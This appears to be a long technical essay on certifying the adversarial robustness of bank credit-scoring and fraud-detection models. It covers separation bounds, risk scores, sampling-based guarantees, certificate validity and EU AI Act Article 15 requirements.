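The limit counts every error equally. In the one-sided example with ε = 0.08, a bank can miss the frauds at 0.40 and 0.62 or wrongly flag the legitimate payments at 0.45 and 0.60. Either choice produces two errors, but the costs would differ. Suppose a $2,000 fraud conflicts with 50 legitimate payments that each cost $10 to investigate. Flagging the legitimate payments adds 50 errors instead of one, but costs $500 instead of $2,000. The bank can weight each record by the cost of misclassifying it and find the cheapest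 set to misclassify, which is still fast to compute for two classes.

Weighting matters most when fraud is rare. A matching can't have more pairs than there are frauds, so on the card data the ceiling never falls below 99.83%, even if an attacker can disguise every fraud. The share of frauds that conflict with at least one legitimate payment is more informative than this ceiling.

### What r-separation guarantees

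A dataset is r-separated if any two records with different labels lie at least 2r apart. Such a dataset has no two-sided conflicts at budgets below r and no one-sided conflicts at budgets below 2r.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that an r-separated population always allows a classifier that is both fully accurate and robust. For two classes, let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the sets of all possible positive and negative records. The classifier returns the sign of

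$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X^-) - \text{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r},$$

where dist is the distance to the nearest record in the set. At a positive record, the distance to $X^+$ is zero and the distance to $X^-$ is at least 2r, so $f$ is at least 1. A change smaller than r alters each distance by less than r, so $f$ falls by less than 1 and stays positive. The same argument works for negative records with the signs reversed.

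They also measured four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while researchers usually test attacks with a budget of 0.031. A two-sided conflict at that budget would require images within 0.062 of each other. Apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, all four datasets were separated at the usual budgets. The paper concludes that image classifiers don't have to sacrifice accuracy for robustness, and that training methods cause the accuracy loss seen in robust training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the amount of training data.

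A bank can't assume that this conclusion carries over, because a loan application may not contain enough information to tell who will repay, whereas a photograph usually contains enough for a person to name the object in it.

### Why separated data may still need a huge tree

The classifier in that proof needs the distance to every possible record, which nobody can calculate in practice. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, ask whether a small decision tree can also classify separated data. They measure the distance between two records by the largest difference in any single feature, and scale each of the $d$ features to lie between −1 and 1.

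They prove that r-separated data always allow a tree with no training errors and a depth of at most

$$\frac{6d}{r}.$$

The proof uses evenly spaced thresholds on each feature, with a spacing of at least r but less than 2r. Two records with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature, so at least one threshold separates them. The tree tests every threshold on every feature, so no leaf can contain records with different labels. Covering the range from −1 to 1 takes at most 6/r thresholds per feature, which gives the total.

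The same construction can make the tree robust if the thresholds are r apart, dividing the space into cells of width r. A positive and a negative record cannot both reach the same cell with changes smaller than r/2, because they would then be less than r/2 + r + r/2 = 2r apart, which separation rules out. The tree can therefore give each empty cell the label of the training records that could reach it, so that no change smaller than r/2 will alter its answer on a training record.

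The tree's depth doesn't depend on the number of training records, but it can still be very large. With 30 features and r = 0.1, a record may have to pass through up to 1,800 questions to reach a leaf.

Some well-separated datasets require a large tree, however it is built. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the dataset of all $2^d$ records whose features are each −1 or +1. A record is positive if an odd number of its features are +1. With two features, this is the pattern on which greedy training failed in the earlier payment example. Records with different labels differ by 2 in at least one feature, so the data are as well separated as the scale allows (r = 1). Yet any tree with an accuracy of $0.5 + \gamma$ must have size at least $\gamma 2^d$.

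Knowing all but one of the features gives no information about the label, because the last feature can still change it. If the path to a leaf doesn't test every feature, the leaf therefore receives equal numbers of positive and negative records and classifies only half of them correctly. Only leaves that receive a single record do better, so a tree needs a great many of them to exceed 50% accuracy. For 30 features and an accuracy of 60%, the formula gives a minimum tree size of 107 million.

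Adding up shallow trees doesn't help with this dataset. If no tree tests all $d$ features on the way to a leaf, each tree's output is uncorrelated with the label, and so is the sum. The sign of the sum is therefore wrong on at least one record. Real credit data are unlikely to follow this pattern, but the example shows that class separation alone doesn't guarantee a model of manageable size.

### A small risk score with a guaranteed radius

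A stronger assumption leads to much smaller models. Data have a linear margin of γ if there are weights $w$, with absolute values that sum to 1, such that

$$w \cdot x \ge \gamma \text{ for positive records and } w \cdot x \le -\gamma \text{ for negative ones.}$$

Such data are also at least γ-separated, because a weighted average can't differ by 2γ between two records unless some feature does.

Moshkovitz and colleagues use the margin to build a risk score, a list of yes-or-no conditions with whole-number points. They first prove that, however the records are weighted by importance, a single condition of the form "feature $i$ is at least θ" gets slightly more than half of them right. Its accuracy can come as close as desired to

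$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

To see why, we first reverse the scale of any feature with a negative weight, so that all weights are positive. We then choose feature $i$ with probability $w_i$ and a threshold uniformly at random between −1 and 1. For a positive record, the chance that the condition holds, meaning that the feature exceeds the threshold, is the weighted average of $(1 + x_i)/2$. This equals $(1 + w \cdot x)/2$, which is at least $(1+\gamma)/2$. For a negative record, the chance that the condition correctly fails is also at least $(1+\gamma)/2$. Since a random condition is right at least this often on average, at least one particular condition must be too.

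Their algorithm, BBM-RS, uses this result repeatedly:

1. It shifts every training record against its label. It lowers each feature of a positive record by a fixed amount τ and raises each feature of a negative record by τ.
2. It finds the condition that gets the largest weighted share of the shifted records right and adds it to the score with one point.
3. It reweights the records by an existing method called boost-by-majority and looks for the next condition. A condition that it chooses four times ends up with four points.
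4. After $T$ rounds, it predicts the positive class if the conditions that hold are worth more than $T/2$ points.

To reach an error rate of η, the number of conditions has to grow in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\eta},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of features.

The shift in the first step makes the score robust. Every condition adds points for higher values, so the model is monotone. Suppose it classifies a positive record correctly after the algorithm has lowered all the record's features by τ. Any change of up to τ to the original record leaves every feature at least as high as in the lowered version, so the model still classifies it as positive. With τ = γ/2, the shifted data still have a margin of γ/2, and the model's accuracy on them is a lower bound on its robust accuracy against changes of up to γ/2.

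According to the formula for scorecards in the previous section, an ordinary linear model with the weights $w$ would be robust up to γ on the same data. The risk score's guaranteed radius is half as large, but the score uses only a few conditions and small whole-number points, so people can check it by hand.

One of the paper's scores predicts whether a customer will open an account after a bank's marketing call. It starts at −7 and adds 4 points if the bank has called before, 2 if the previous call succeeded, 4 if a measure of changes in employment is below −1, 2 if the customer is at least 75, and 2 if the call comes in the first quarter of the year. A customer who meets only the first two conditions has −7 + 4 + 2 = −1 points, so the model predicts that they won't open an account. If the employment condition also holds, the total is +3 and the model predicts that they will.

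### How separated financial datasets are

Moshkovitz and colleagues measured class separation in 13 public datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. They removed as few records as possible until no two records with different labels were nearly identical, then measured the distance between the closest remaining pair with different labels. Finding the smallest set to remove is a hard problem for linear separation, so they used an approximation there. The table shows the four datasets closest to banking, and only the first is about credit risk.

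| Dataset | Features (binary) | Removed to separate | Closest pair left, 2r | Removed for a linear margin | Margin γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 17 (17) | 21% | 1.00 | 30% | 0.33 |
| Bank marketing, binary version | 57 (57) | 3% | 1.00 | 10% | 0.33 |
| Bank marketing, mixed version | 63 (53) | 0% | 0.0004 | 9% | 0.00002 |
| Income above $50,000 | 36 (36) | 12% | 1.00 | 16% | 0.001 |

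All the FICO features are binary, so two records are either identical or a distance of 1 apart. The 21% are therefore records with an identical counterpart that has the other label. No model that uses only these 17 features can classify more than 79% of this dataset correctly, even without an attacker. The four types of model in the paper had test accuracies of 71% or 72%.

A distance of 1 comes from the encoding, so it isn't evidence of strong class separation. With two-sided attacks, the ceiling on the FICO data stays at 79% for every budget below 0.5. At 0.5, all records conflict and the ceiling drops to 52%, the share of the more common class. Neither figure measures the limit for an applicant who can fake one or two answers. In a 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues warn that this distance is meaningless for binary features because all different records are equally far apart. A lender could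 instead count the fields that differ. If both sides can change up to $k$ fields, two records with different labels conflict when they differ in at most $2k$ fields.

To judge robustness from class separation, we need to know the radius, because any dataset is separated at some radius unless it has identical records with different labels. Adding the exact time of each payment, for example, would separate almost any payment data. The mixed version of the marketing data is fully separated without any removals, but its r is only 0.0002, which is $40 on an income field scaled from $0 to $200,000.

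Even with its radius, the figure describes only the closest pair. One pair among 41,188 records could produce 0.0004 even if all the others are far apart. A bank learns more by calculating the ceiling at several budgets, as Vos and Verwer do, because that shows how many records conflict and how quickly that number grows as the budget increases.

The theory also explains little of the risk score's performance on these data. For the mixed marketing data, γ is 0.00002, so the guaranteed radius is 0.00001 and the formula for the number of conditions contains a factor of 2.5 billion. In practice, BBM-RS used an average of 4.5 parameters, and the average r* on correctly classified test records was 0.50, compared with 0.12 for ordinary trees and 0.18 for robust ones. Its accuracy was 90%, but always predicting that the customer won't open an account would be right 89% of the time, and the predictions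 of a model that almost always gives the same answer are hard to change. On the FICO data, BBM-RS and both kinds of tree had an r* of 0.50 because trees put the threshold for a binary feature halfway between 0 and 1.

### From a sample to new records

No model can be robustly right on both of two conflicting records, but a sample without conflicts does not show that a model can be robustly right on new records. Suppose a dataset has 30 independent features, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides each label. With ε = 0.05, two records conflict only if they are within 0.10 of each other in all 30 features. The chance of that is about 2 in 10²², so even 115 million pairs would almost certainly contain no conflict. The ceiling on robust accuracy for the sample would then be 100%, although no model could be right on more than half of new records.

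Real financial features are correlated and often take only a few values, so conflicts are more common than this. But the ceiling computed from a sample is still too high on average, because it assumes the best model for each sample is chosen with hindsight. Yang and colleagues (2020) say their image measurements don't imply that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the whole population. They expect both to be possible on their test sets, because close pairs with different labels are too rare to appear there.

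Other researchers study the population directly. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further limits on the error of the best possible classifier under attack. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) examines when a model can approach that classifier as the data grow. Its method is adversarial pruning, which deletes the fewest training records needed to remove all conflicts and then trains an ordinary model, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, on the rest. A bank that uses pruning has to leave its test data untouched, because deleting the hardest cases would make its reported robust accuracy higher than it would achieve on real payments.

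### What widens or narrows the gap

Fields that the attacker can't change are the most useful source of separation. Suppose the bank in the example also knows whether each account is new. The frauds at 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90 and the legitimate payment at 0.25 come from new accounts, and the other four payments come from old ones. A payment from a new account can no longer conflict with one from an old account. With ε = 0.08 on both sides, the largest matching shrinks from four pairs to two, and the limit rises from 4 of 8 to 6 of 8.

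This also shows exactly how much is lost by hiding every mutable field. An attacker who can set those fields to any value can make two records identical whenever their immutable fields match, so the ceiling depends only on the immutable fields. In HomeCredit, only five of the 33 fields are immutable, so applicants with the same five values but different outcomes would all conflict.

Vos and Verwer expect their bound to help with choosing robust features. A bank could compare the ceiling with and without a field, but a rise isn't always evidence that the field is useful. When the limits on changes are set separately for each field, adding a field can remove conflicts but can't create them. A random customer number that nobody can change would raise the ceiling to 100%, although it wouldn't help the model classify new customers.

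Fraudsters can narrow the gap by imitating customers. A budget covers changes to the frauds in the bank's records, but a thief who knows what normal spending looks like may plan a different payment from the start. If a fraud at 0.77 replaces the one at 0.90, it lies only 0.02 from the legitimate payment at 0.75. With one-sided attacks and ε = 0.03, the limit then falls from 7 of 8 to 6 of 8. The bank therefore has to recalculate the limit as new fraud cases arrive, even if its model and budget stay the same.

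Wrong labels have the same effect as real overlap. The payment at 0.60 might be a fraud that the cardholder never noticed. Correcting its label would then remove the conflict with the fraud at 0.62 and raise the two-sided limit at ε = 0.03 from 6 of 8 to 7 of 8. In this case, investigating the payment would improve measured robustness more than retraining the model.

When identical records have different labels, often both labels are correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe 852 people in a dataset on reoffending who have identical values for every recorded feature. Within two years, 542 of them reoffended and 310 didn't, so any model that uses only those features is wrong about at least 310. Borrowers with identical applications can also have different outcomes, for example because one loses a job. A lender that treats such pairs as label noise and deletes them will overestimate how many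 applicants any model could classify correctly, with or without an attack.

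## From certified cases to a claim about the deployed model

A certificate holds for one record and one version of a model. A bank usually wants to know something broader, such as how many of next month's frauds a fraudster could disguise. To estimate that, it needs a representative sample of frauds, and it needs to know that the deployed system still matches the certified model.

### What a sample of certified frauds supports

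Suppose a bank draws 300 frauds at random from those its detector has flagged, and its verifier certifies all 300 at the chosen budget. An attacker might still be able to flip some of the frauds outside the sample. If the share of such frauds is $q$, the chance of drawing 300 frauds without including any of them is $(1-q)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

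The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that an attacker within the budget could flip the detector's decision on at most about 1% of the frauds it flags. The bound is much weaker if the sample is small or if some records lack a certificate, for example because the solver ran out of time.

| Frauds in the sample | Frauds without a certificate | 95% upper bound on the share an attacker could flip |
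|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 15 | 7.6% |
| 97 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |

The last three rows show how rare fraud weakens the claim. The card-payment test set that Zeng and colleagues use, a fifth of a 10% subsample, contains only about ten frauds. Even if the model flagged all ten and a verifier certified them all, an attacker might still be able to flip up to 26% of such frauds. The thousands of honest payments in the test set don't improve this bound. A fifth of the full dataset would contain about 97 frauds, and a bank with the same fraud rate would need about 176,000 test payments to get 300. Loan defaults are less of a problem because they are more common. At a default rate of 20%, 1,500 loans would contain about 300 defaults.

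The certified share that can be guaranteed also depends on the formula. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) extends guarantees about single examples to a population using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can differ from the true average. If all 300 frauds in a sample are certified, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a certified share of at least 92%, while the exact calculation guarantees at least 99%.

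Both calculations assume that the frauds are independent draws. Fraud often comes in campaigns, where one group uses the same trick on many cards. If the 300 frauds came from 30 campaigns and those within a campaign were nearly identical, the sample would provide little more information than 30 independent frauds, and the bound would be closer to 10%. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds. In credit, a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, but it doesn't need to know this to certify the model's decisions. It can sample declined applications and bound the share that an attacker could turn into approvals.

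A small share of frauds can also account for a large share of the money. If an attacker could flip the model's decision on 1% of frauds, and those average $20,000 while the rest average $200, about half of the money is at risk. The bank should therefore sample large frauds separately and calculate a bound for them.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes how the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA audits machine learning systems. The provider sets minimum performance requirements, and a statistical test must show that the system exceeds them. In one example, the minimum accuracy is 90% and the system gets 94% of its test records right. This result isn't enough evidence with 100 records (p = 0.117), but it is with 200 (p = 0.032). If a bank required at least 99% of flagged frauds to be safe, it would need a sample of 299 frauds that were all certified,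 or 473 with all but one certified.

### PROSAC: a statistical guarantee against chosen attacks

A bank that can't compute certificates for its model can apply similar reasoning to attack results. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, propose a formal test for this. Many attacks have settings, such as the number of steps, and an attacker can choose whichever settings work best. The test therefore concerns the highest risk over a finite list of settings Λ:

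$$R^* = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} P\big(f(X) = Y \text{ and } f(A_\lambda(X)) \ne Y\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $Y$ is the correct answer for record $X$, and $A_\lambda(X)$ is the altered record that the attack produces with settings λ. The risk is the share of all records that the model gets right before the attack and wrong after it. The budget and the distance measure stay fixed.

A model is (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that a model with a risk above α would pass with probability at most ζ. With α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05, a model has at most a 5% chance of passing if the attack succeeds on more than 10% of records. This doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of having a risk of 10% or less.

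The tester runs the attack on $n$ calibration records, which must be independent of the training data, and calculates a p-value for each setting:

$$p(\lambda) = \min\left\{e^{-n\,h(\hat R_\lambda,\,\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R_\lambda \rceil\big)\right\},$$

$$h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

$\hat R_\lambda$ is the share of calibration records that the attack flipped, and Bin(n, α) is a binomial count of flips with probability α per record. Each term is an upper bound on the chance of seeing so few flips if the true risk were α. The model passes if the p-value for every setting is at most ζ.

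If the attack never succeeds, the p-value is $(1-\alpha)^n$, as for the certified frauds. A model can therefore pass at α = 1% with a sample of 300 frauds and no flips. With ten frauds and no flips, it fails even at α = 10%, because the p-value is 0.35.

Feng and colleagues tested nine image classifiers on 1,000 photographs with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. By their formula, a classifier passes if no setting of the attack changes its classification of more than about 80 photographs. They used four attacks, two of which need access to the model's internals. Larger networks generally did better than smaller ones of the same type, and adversarial training improved safety but reduced ordinary accuracy. Because trying every setting is slow, they also used a search that chooses the next setting based on earlier results. On one network with 100 combinations of settings, the search gave a higher, and therefore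 more cautious, p-value than trying them all. None of the experiments used financial data.

PROSAC covers only the attacks that the tester runs. A gradient-based attack on boosted trees would change almost none of the model's decisions, so the model could pass the test and still be easy to fool. The test also allows some failures and doesn't identify which records are at risk. A safe model can also fail the test, because the method limits only the chance of passing an unsafe one. For a bank with a working verifier, the 300-fraud calculation is more useful because its result applies to any attack within the budget.

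### Certifying each decision as it arrives

A bank can also compute a certificate for each new payment before it decides. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes models that give an answer only if a certifier confirms it. If such a model lets a disguised fraud through with a certificate, every record within the budget gets the same answer, including the thief's original payment, so the disguise made no difference. If the cost of a change depends on its direction, the certificate has to cover all the records the thief could have started from.

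This avoids the sampling problem, but the check must be fast. For the tree ensembles that Chen and colleagues tested, one check with the multi-level bound took at most about a third of a second on average. The bank would also have to decide what to do with payments that fail the check, many of which would be honest. Sending them all to investigators could cost more than the fraud it prevents. The check also doesn't help with frauds that the model would miss even without any disguise.

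### The data and rules around the model

A certificate starts from the model's inputs, but the applicant or thief acts earlier in the process. *ICT risks when using AI*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, describes a lending process in which customers upload pay slips and bank statements, software extracts figures from them, and later steps turn those figures into features. A single misread digit can then make the whole risk calculation wrong. A lender that certifies its model by treating the extracted income as a field nobody can change is assuming that the software reads documents correctly and that someone would notice a forgery.

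Missing values can cause a similar problem. Suppose the lender with the toy credit model replaces a blank income with the average, $90,000. The applicant who earns $76,000 and wants $17,000 can leave the box empty, score 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 and get approved. A certificate covering stated incomes from $70,000 to $82,000 would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover a blank. The budget has to describe how people can change the raw data, and the certified range has to include every feature value that could result.

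The rules around the model can also undo a guarantee. If payments below $50 skip the fraud model, a thief can replace one $480 purchase with ten of $48. If the bank approves payments whenever the scoring service is too slow, a thief can try to slow it down. A correct alert doesn't stop a fraud if the bank lets the payment through and nobody reviews the alert in time.

Some rules make an attack harder. For example, Zeng and colleagues note that a system can reject invalid records before they reach the model. A bank that uses such a check can leave those records out of its certificates, but its claim then holds only while the check is running. If someone turns the check off to reduce complaints, the bank has to certify the model for those records too.

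Rounding may also make the deployed model's scores differ slightly from those of the model in the verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that all the state-of-the-art neural network verifiers they know of fail to guarantee the safety of deployed networks. They built networks that detect how the system running them rounds and orders its calculations, and these misled every verifier they tested. Such a network has to be designed maliciously, so the attack is mainly a concern when a bank buys a model from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. If the model wasn't designed to mislead the verifier, requiring a small margin around the cut-off would guard against many rounding errors. The bank can also run its test records through the live system, from raw data to final decision, and compare the scores with those in the verifier.

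### What ends a certificate's validity

Some changes invalidate the certificates themselves, while others leave them valid but less useful.

| Change | Certificates for individual records | Estimated share of safe records |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No longer apply | No longer applies |
| New cut-off | Need a new comparison | Needs recalculating |
| Drift in payments or applicants | Still hold | May be wrong |
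| New data source or feature calculation | Hold only for the same inputs | May be wrong |
| New or cheaper ways to alter records | Hold for the old budget | Doesn't cover the new attacker |

A new cut-off is the easiest change to handle if the bank has stored the lowest score each record could reach, not just whether the record was certified. In the three-tree payment model, the flagged payment can't score below +0.8 at a budget of 0.15 per field, so its certificate remains valid for any cut-off below 0.8.

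Retraining is harder, because a new model can be more robust on average yet fail on cases the old one handled. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven robust image classifiers on 2,000 test images. When they replaced a model with a more robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images lost their robustness under attack. In one case, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images, even though 126 images that had withstood the attack no longer did. The researchers' training method reduced such failures by only 0.18 percentage points on average. A bank should therefore compare the old and new models record by record, especially for large payments.

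Testing each new version also increases the chance that a bad one passes. If a bank tests 12 inadequate versions a year on fresh samples, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the overall chance at 5%. In fixed sequence testing, the bank tests every version at the full 5% level, but after one failure no later version can pass. In the fallback procedure, the bank divides the 5% between the versions in advance, and when a version passes, its share is added to the next version's. With 12 equal shares, the first version must pass at the 0.42% level, where 300 certified frauds give an upper bound of 1.8% instead of 1.0%.

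Drift doesn't affect a proof about an old record, but the old sample may no longer represent current payments. If a fifth of next year's frauds are of a new kind and the rest resemble the sample, the 1% bound rises to 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or almost 21%. Some methods allow for limited drift in advance. For example, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a bound on a model's expected loss that holds for every population within a set distance of the original one. A new kind of fraud could easily shift the population beyond that distance.

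Evidence from images is mixed. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, found that both certified robustness and robustness against attacks carried over to unseen types of image, but how well they did so correlated poorly with how similar the images looked. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) trained and tested models on altered versions of a dataset that kept the meaning of the images. Ordinary accuracy stayed stable, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models did not. A bank that retrains on new data with the same method therefore can't assume it will get the same robustness.

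A bank can't always wait for labels to monitor its model, since a loan may take years to default. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest watching the inputs for shifts and then checking performance on a small set of newly labelled records. Certificates can also provide a warning, because they don't require labels. If the certified share of flagged payments drops sharply in a week, the bank can investigate before it knows which payments were fraudulent.

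A better search algorithm can overturn a robustness result based on attacks, but not a valid certificate. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, found that several published defences had much lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. A certificate can become inadequate when what attackers can do changes. Kireev and colleagues assumed that another payment card costs an attacker $20. If the price fell to $8, an attacker with a $10 budget could switch cards, and a certificate based on the old price would not cover that attack.

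### What a usable robustness statement contains

Safety engineers have an established format for claims of this kind, the assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a requirement. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists six main elements of Goal Structuring Notation, the most popular graphical notation for assurance cases: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. For a fraud detector, the goal could be that at least 60% of frauds are safe from a specified attacker. The strategy would divide this into claims about the model, the sample and the live system, and the solutions would be the evidence for each. The context would include the model version, and the justifications would explain the attacker's budget.

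*LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that the notation also has a symbol for a line of argument that still needs work. A bank could use it for parts of the live system that it hasn't tested. *SmartGSN* (2024) describes reusable templates for recurring arguments, so a bank could use the same structure for several models.

The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue comes closer to covering what a bank needs. It requires a description of how the data arise, the technical conditions for using the system, and a sampling method that an outsider could repeat. For adversarial inputs, it calls for an assessment of possible attacks using a meaningful distance measure, an assessment of possible defences, and tests with current attack algorithms. A mathematical certificate would go beyond those tests. The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI),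 also suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document reviews.

The following statement for an invented card-fraud detector combines these elements with the needs of certification.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4.2 with its cut-off, feature calculations and payment rules as of July 1, 2026 |
| Attacker | A thief with stolen card details who can choose the amount, merchant, device and email domain, but can't change the card's history |
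| Budget and reason | Up to $30 per payment, based on past fraud cases and test purchases in May 2026 |
| Data | 1,000 frauds and 20,000 honest payments, drawn at random from April to June 2026 |
| Results for fraud | 640 flagged and certified; 100 flagged but flipped by an attack; 60 flagged but unresolved; 200 missed without an attack |
| Results for honest payments | 300 false alarms |
| Amount at risk | Certified frauds account for 46% of the money in the fraud sample |
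| Confidence | At least 61% of all such frauds are flagged and certifiable, with 95% confidence |
| Renewal | After any retraining or change to the rules or feature calculations, after a set drop in the certified share, or by December 31, 2026 |

The bank could accurately report that it had certified 80% of flagged frauds, 64% of all frauds or 46% of the money. Any one of these figures can mislead on its own, so the reader also needs the counts behind it, including the 60 unresolved cases.

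The bank should explain its choice of budget in as much detail as it reports the results. A limit of $30 may be realistic for a $60 payment but is probably too low for one of $2,000. The bank could use a higher budget for large payments or state that the certificates don't cover attackers who spend more than $30. It should also set a date to recheck the prices, because they can change even if the model doesn't.

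## What European Union law and supervisors require

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, names adversarial examples and requires some AI providers to take measures against them. The duty covers models that score consumers for credit, but generally not fraud detectors. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Banking and payments law already covers both types of model, but in more general terms.

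### Which models are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 5(b) includes systems used to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". It ends "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", as quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*. The point covers only natural persons, so it doesn't apply to credit scores for companies.

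The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk because it determines access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and because it can lead to discrimination, according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Exposure to attack isn't among the reasons, so the Act's rule on adversarial inputs doesn't cover fraud detectors, even though some of the people trying to fool them are professional fraudsters.

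A model that scores card payments doesn't assess creditworthiness, so it would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception. The exception matters for systems between fraud detection and credit assessment, such as one that looks for invented incomes in loan applications. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on classification. They aren't binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) says authorities are likely to use them as a benchmark. Under the draft, as summarised in Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a system isn't high-risk if its main purpose is detecting fraud. Anti-money-laundering systems normally aren't high-risk either, unless the provider also intends them to assess creditworthiness. A credit model that uses a fraud score as an input is still high-risk.

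The European Commission gives further examples on its AI Act service desk.

| Use of the system | High-risk under point 5(b)? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's payment behaviour and income for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Credit agency scores that other companies use to decide on loans or housing | Yes |
| Grouping customers for marketing, with no part in credit assessment | No |
| Monitoring existing loans for early signs of default, for internal prudential purposes | No |
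| Valuing collateral only | No |
| Deciding on margin credit for trading | No |
| Telling applicants how their answers may affect the chance of approval | No, if it plays no part in the assessment |

The last of these could help an attacker, because an applicant could try different answers until the chance of approval rises, as in a score-based attack. Article 15 does not apply to the advice tool itself, but the credit model behind it has to be robust to what applicants learn from the tool.

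The fraud exception applies only to point 5(b). The Commission treats a system that flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits as high-risk, because a flag can delay or block the benefit. A bank's fraud alert can also block a payment that someone urgently needs, so the different treatment comes more from the Act's definitions than from the effect on people.

The recital on credit scores also excludes from the high-risk category systems that Union law provides for calculating banks' capital requirements. But a bank that uses its own ratings to calculate capital must give those ratings an essential role in approving credit. A consumer rating model used for both purposes would probably be high-risk because of its role in lending.

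### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Two paragraphs bear most directly on altered inputs:

- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Backup plans are one way to achieve this.
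- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. These include poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the paragraph calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

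The word "appropriate" gives providers a lot of discretion. Suppose the lender with the toy credit model checks every stated income against a payslip. It could argue that a small attack budget is appropriate because forging a payslip costs money, or that the check makes measures inside the model unnecessary. A competitor that doesn't check incomes couldn't make either argument, even with an identical model. This flexibility is reasonable, but it means two lenders could both comply while having very different certified accuracies.

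Article 8 limits providers' discretion somewhat by requiring them to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A lender that tested its boosted trees only with a gradient-based attack would have a weak case for compliance, because such an attack fails on almost any tree ensemble. As verifiers become faster and easier to use, a supervisor could also reasonably ask why a lender hadn't used one.

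Article 15 requires providers to declare only accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which they tested the system. A bank that buys a scoring model should therefore receive some information about how well the model resists attack. Neither article prescribes a format, so the seller could give anything from a single attack result to the full list of budgets, counts and assumptions that a usable robustness statement needs.

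Article 15 also requires the system to keep performing consistently after its model is retrained, but certificates for the old model do not cover the new one.

### Whether robustness includes attacks

In machine learning, robustness covers both deliberate attacks and natural changes, such as a shift in who applies for loans. The word may have a narrower meaning in the EU AI Act. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare Article 15 with machine-learning research and find shortcomings in the provision. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, they link "robustness" in paragraph 4 to resistance to natural changes and noise, and "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5 to resistance to attacks.

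A recital in the Omnibus gives this reading some support. It lists "poor robustness or accuracy" separately from "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the Act addresses. On this narrower reading, what researchers call adversarial robustness is legally a matter of cybersecurity. But recitals aren't binding, and a court could still read "robustness" in paragraph 1 broadly enough to include attacks.

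This could affect how providers measure adversarial robustness. Paragraph 2 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. The resulting methods could cover drift and noise but leave out attacks. That would be a serious omission because, as FraudBench showed, results against attackers depend heavily on the method.

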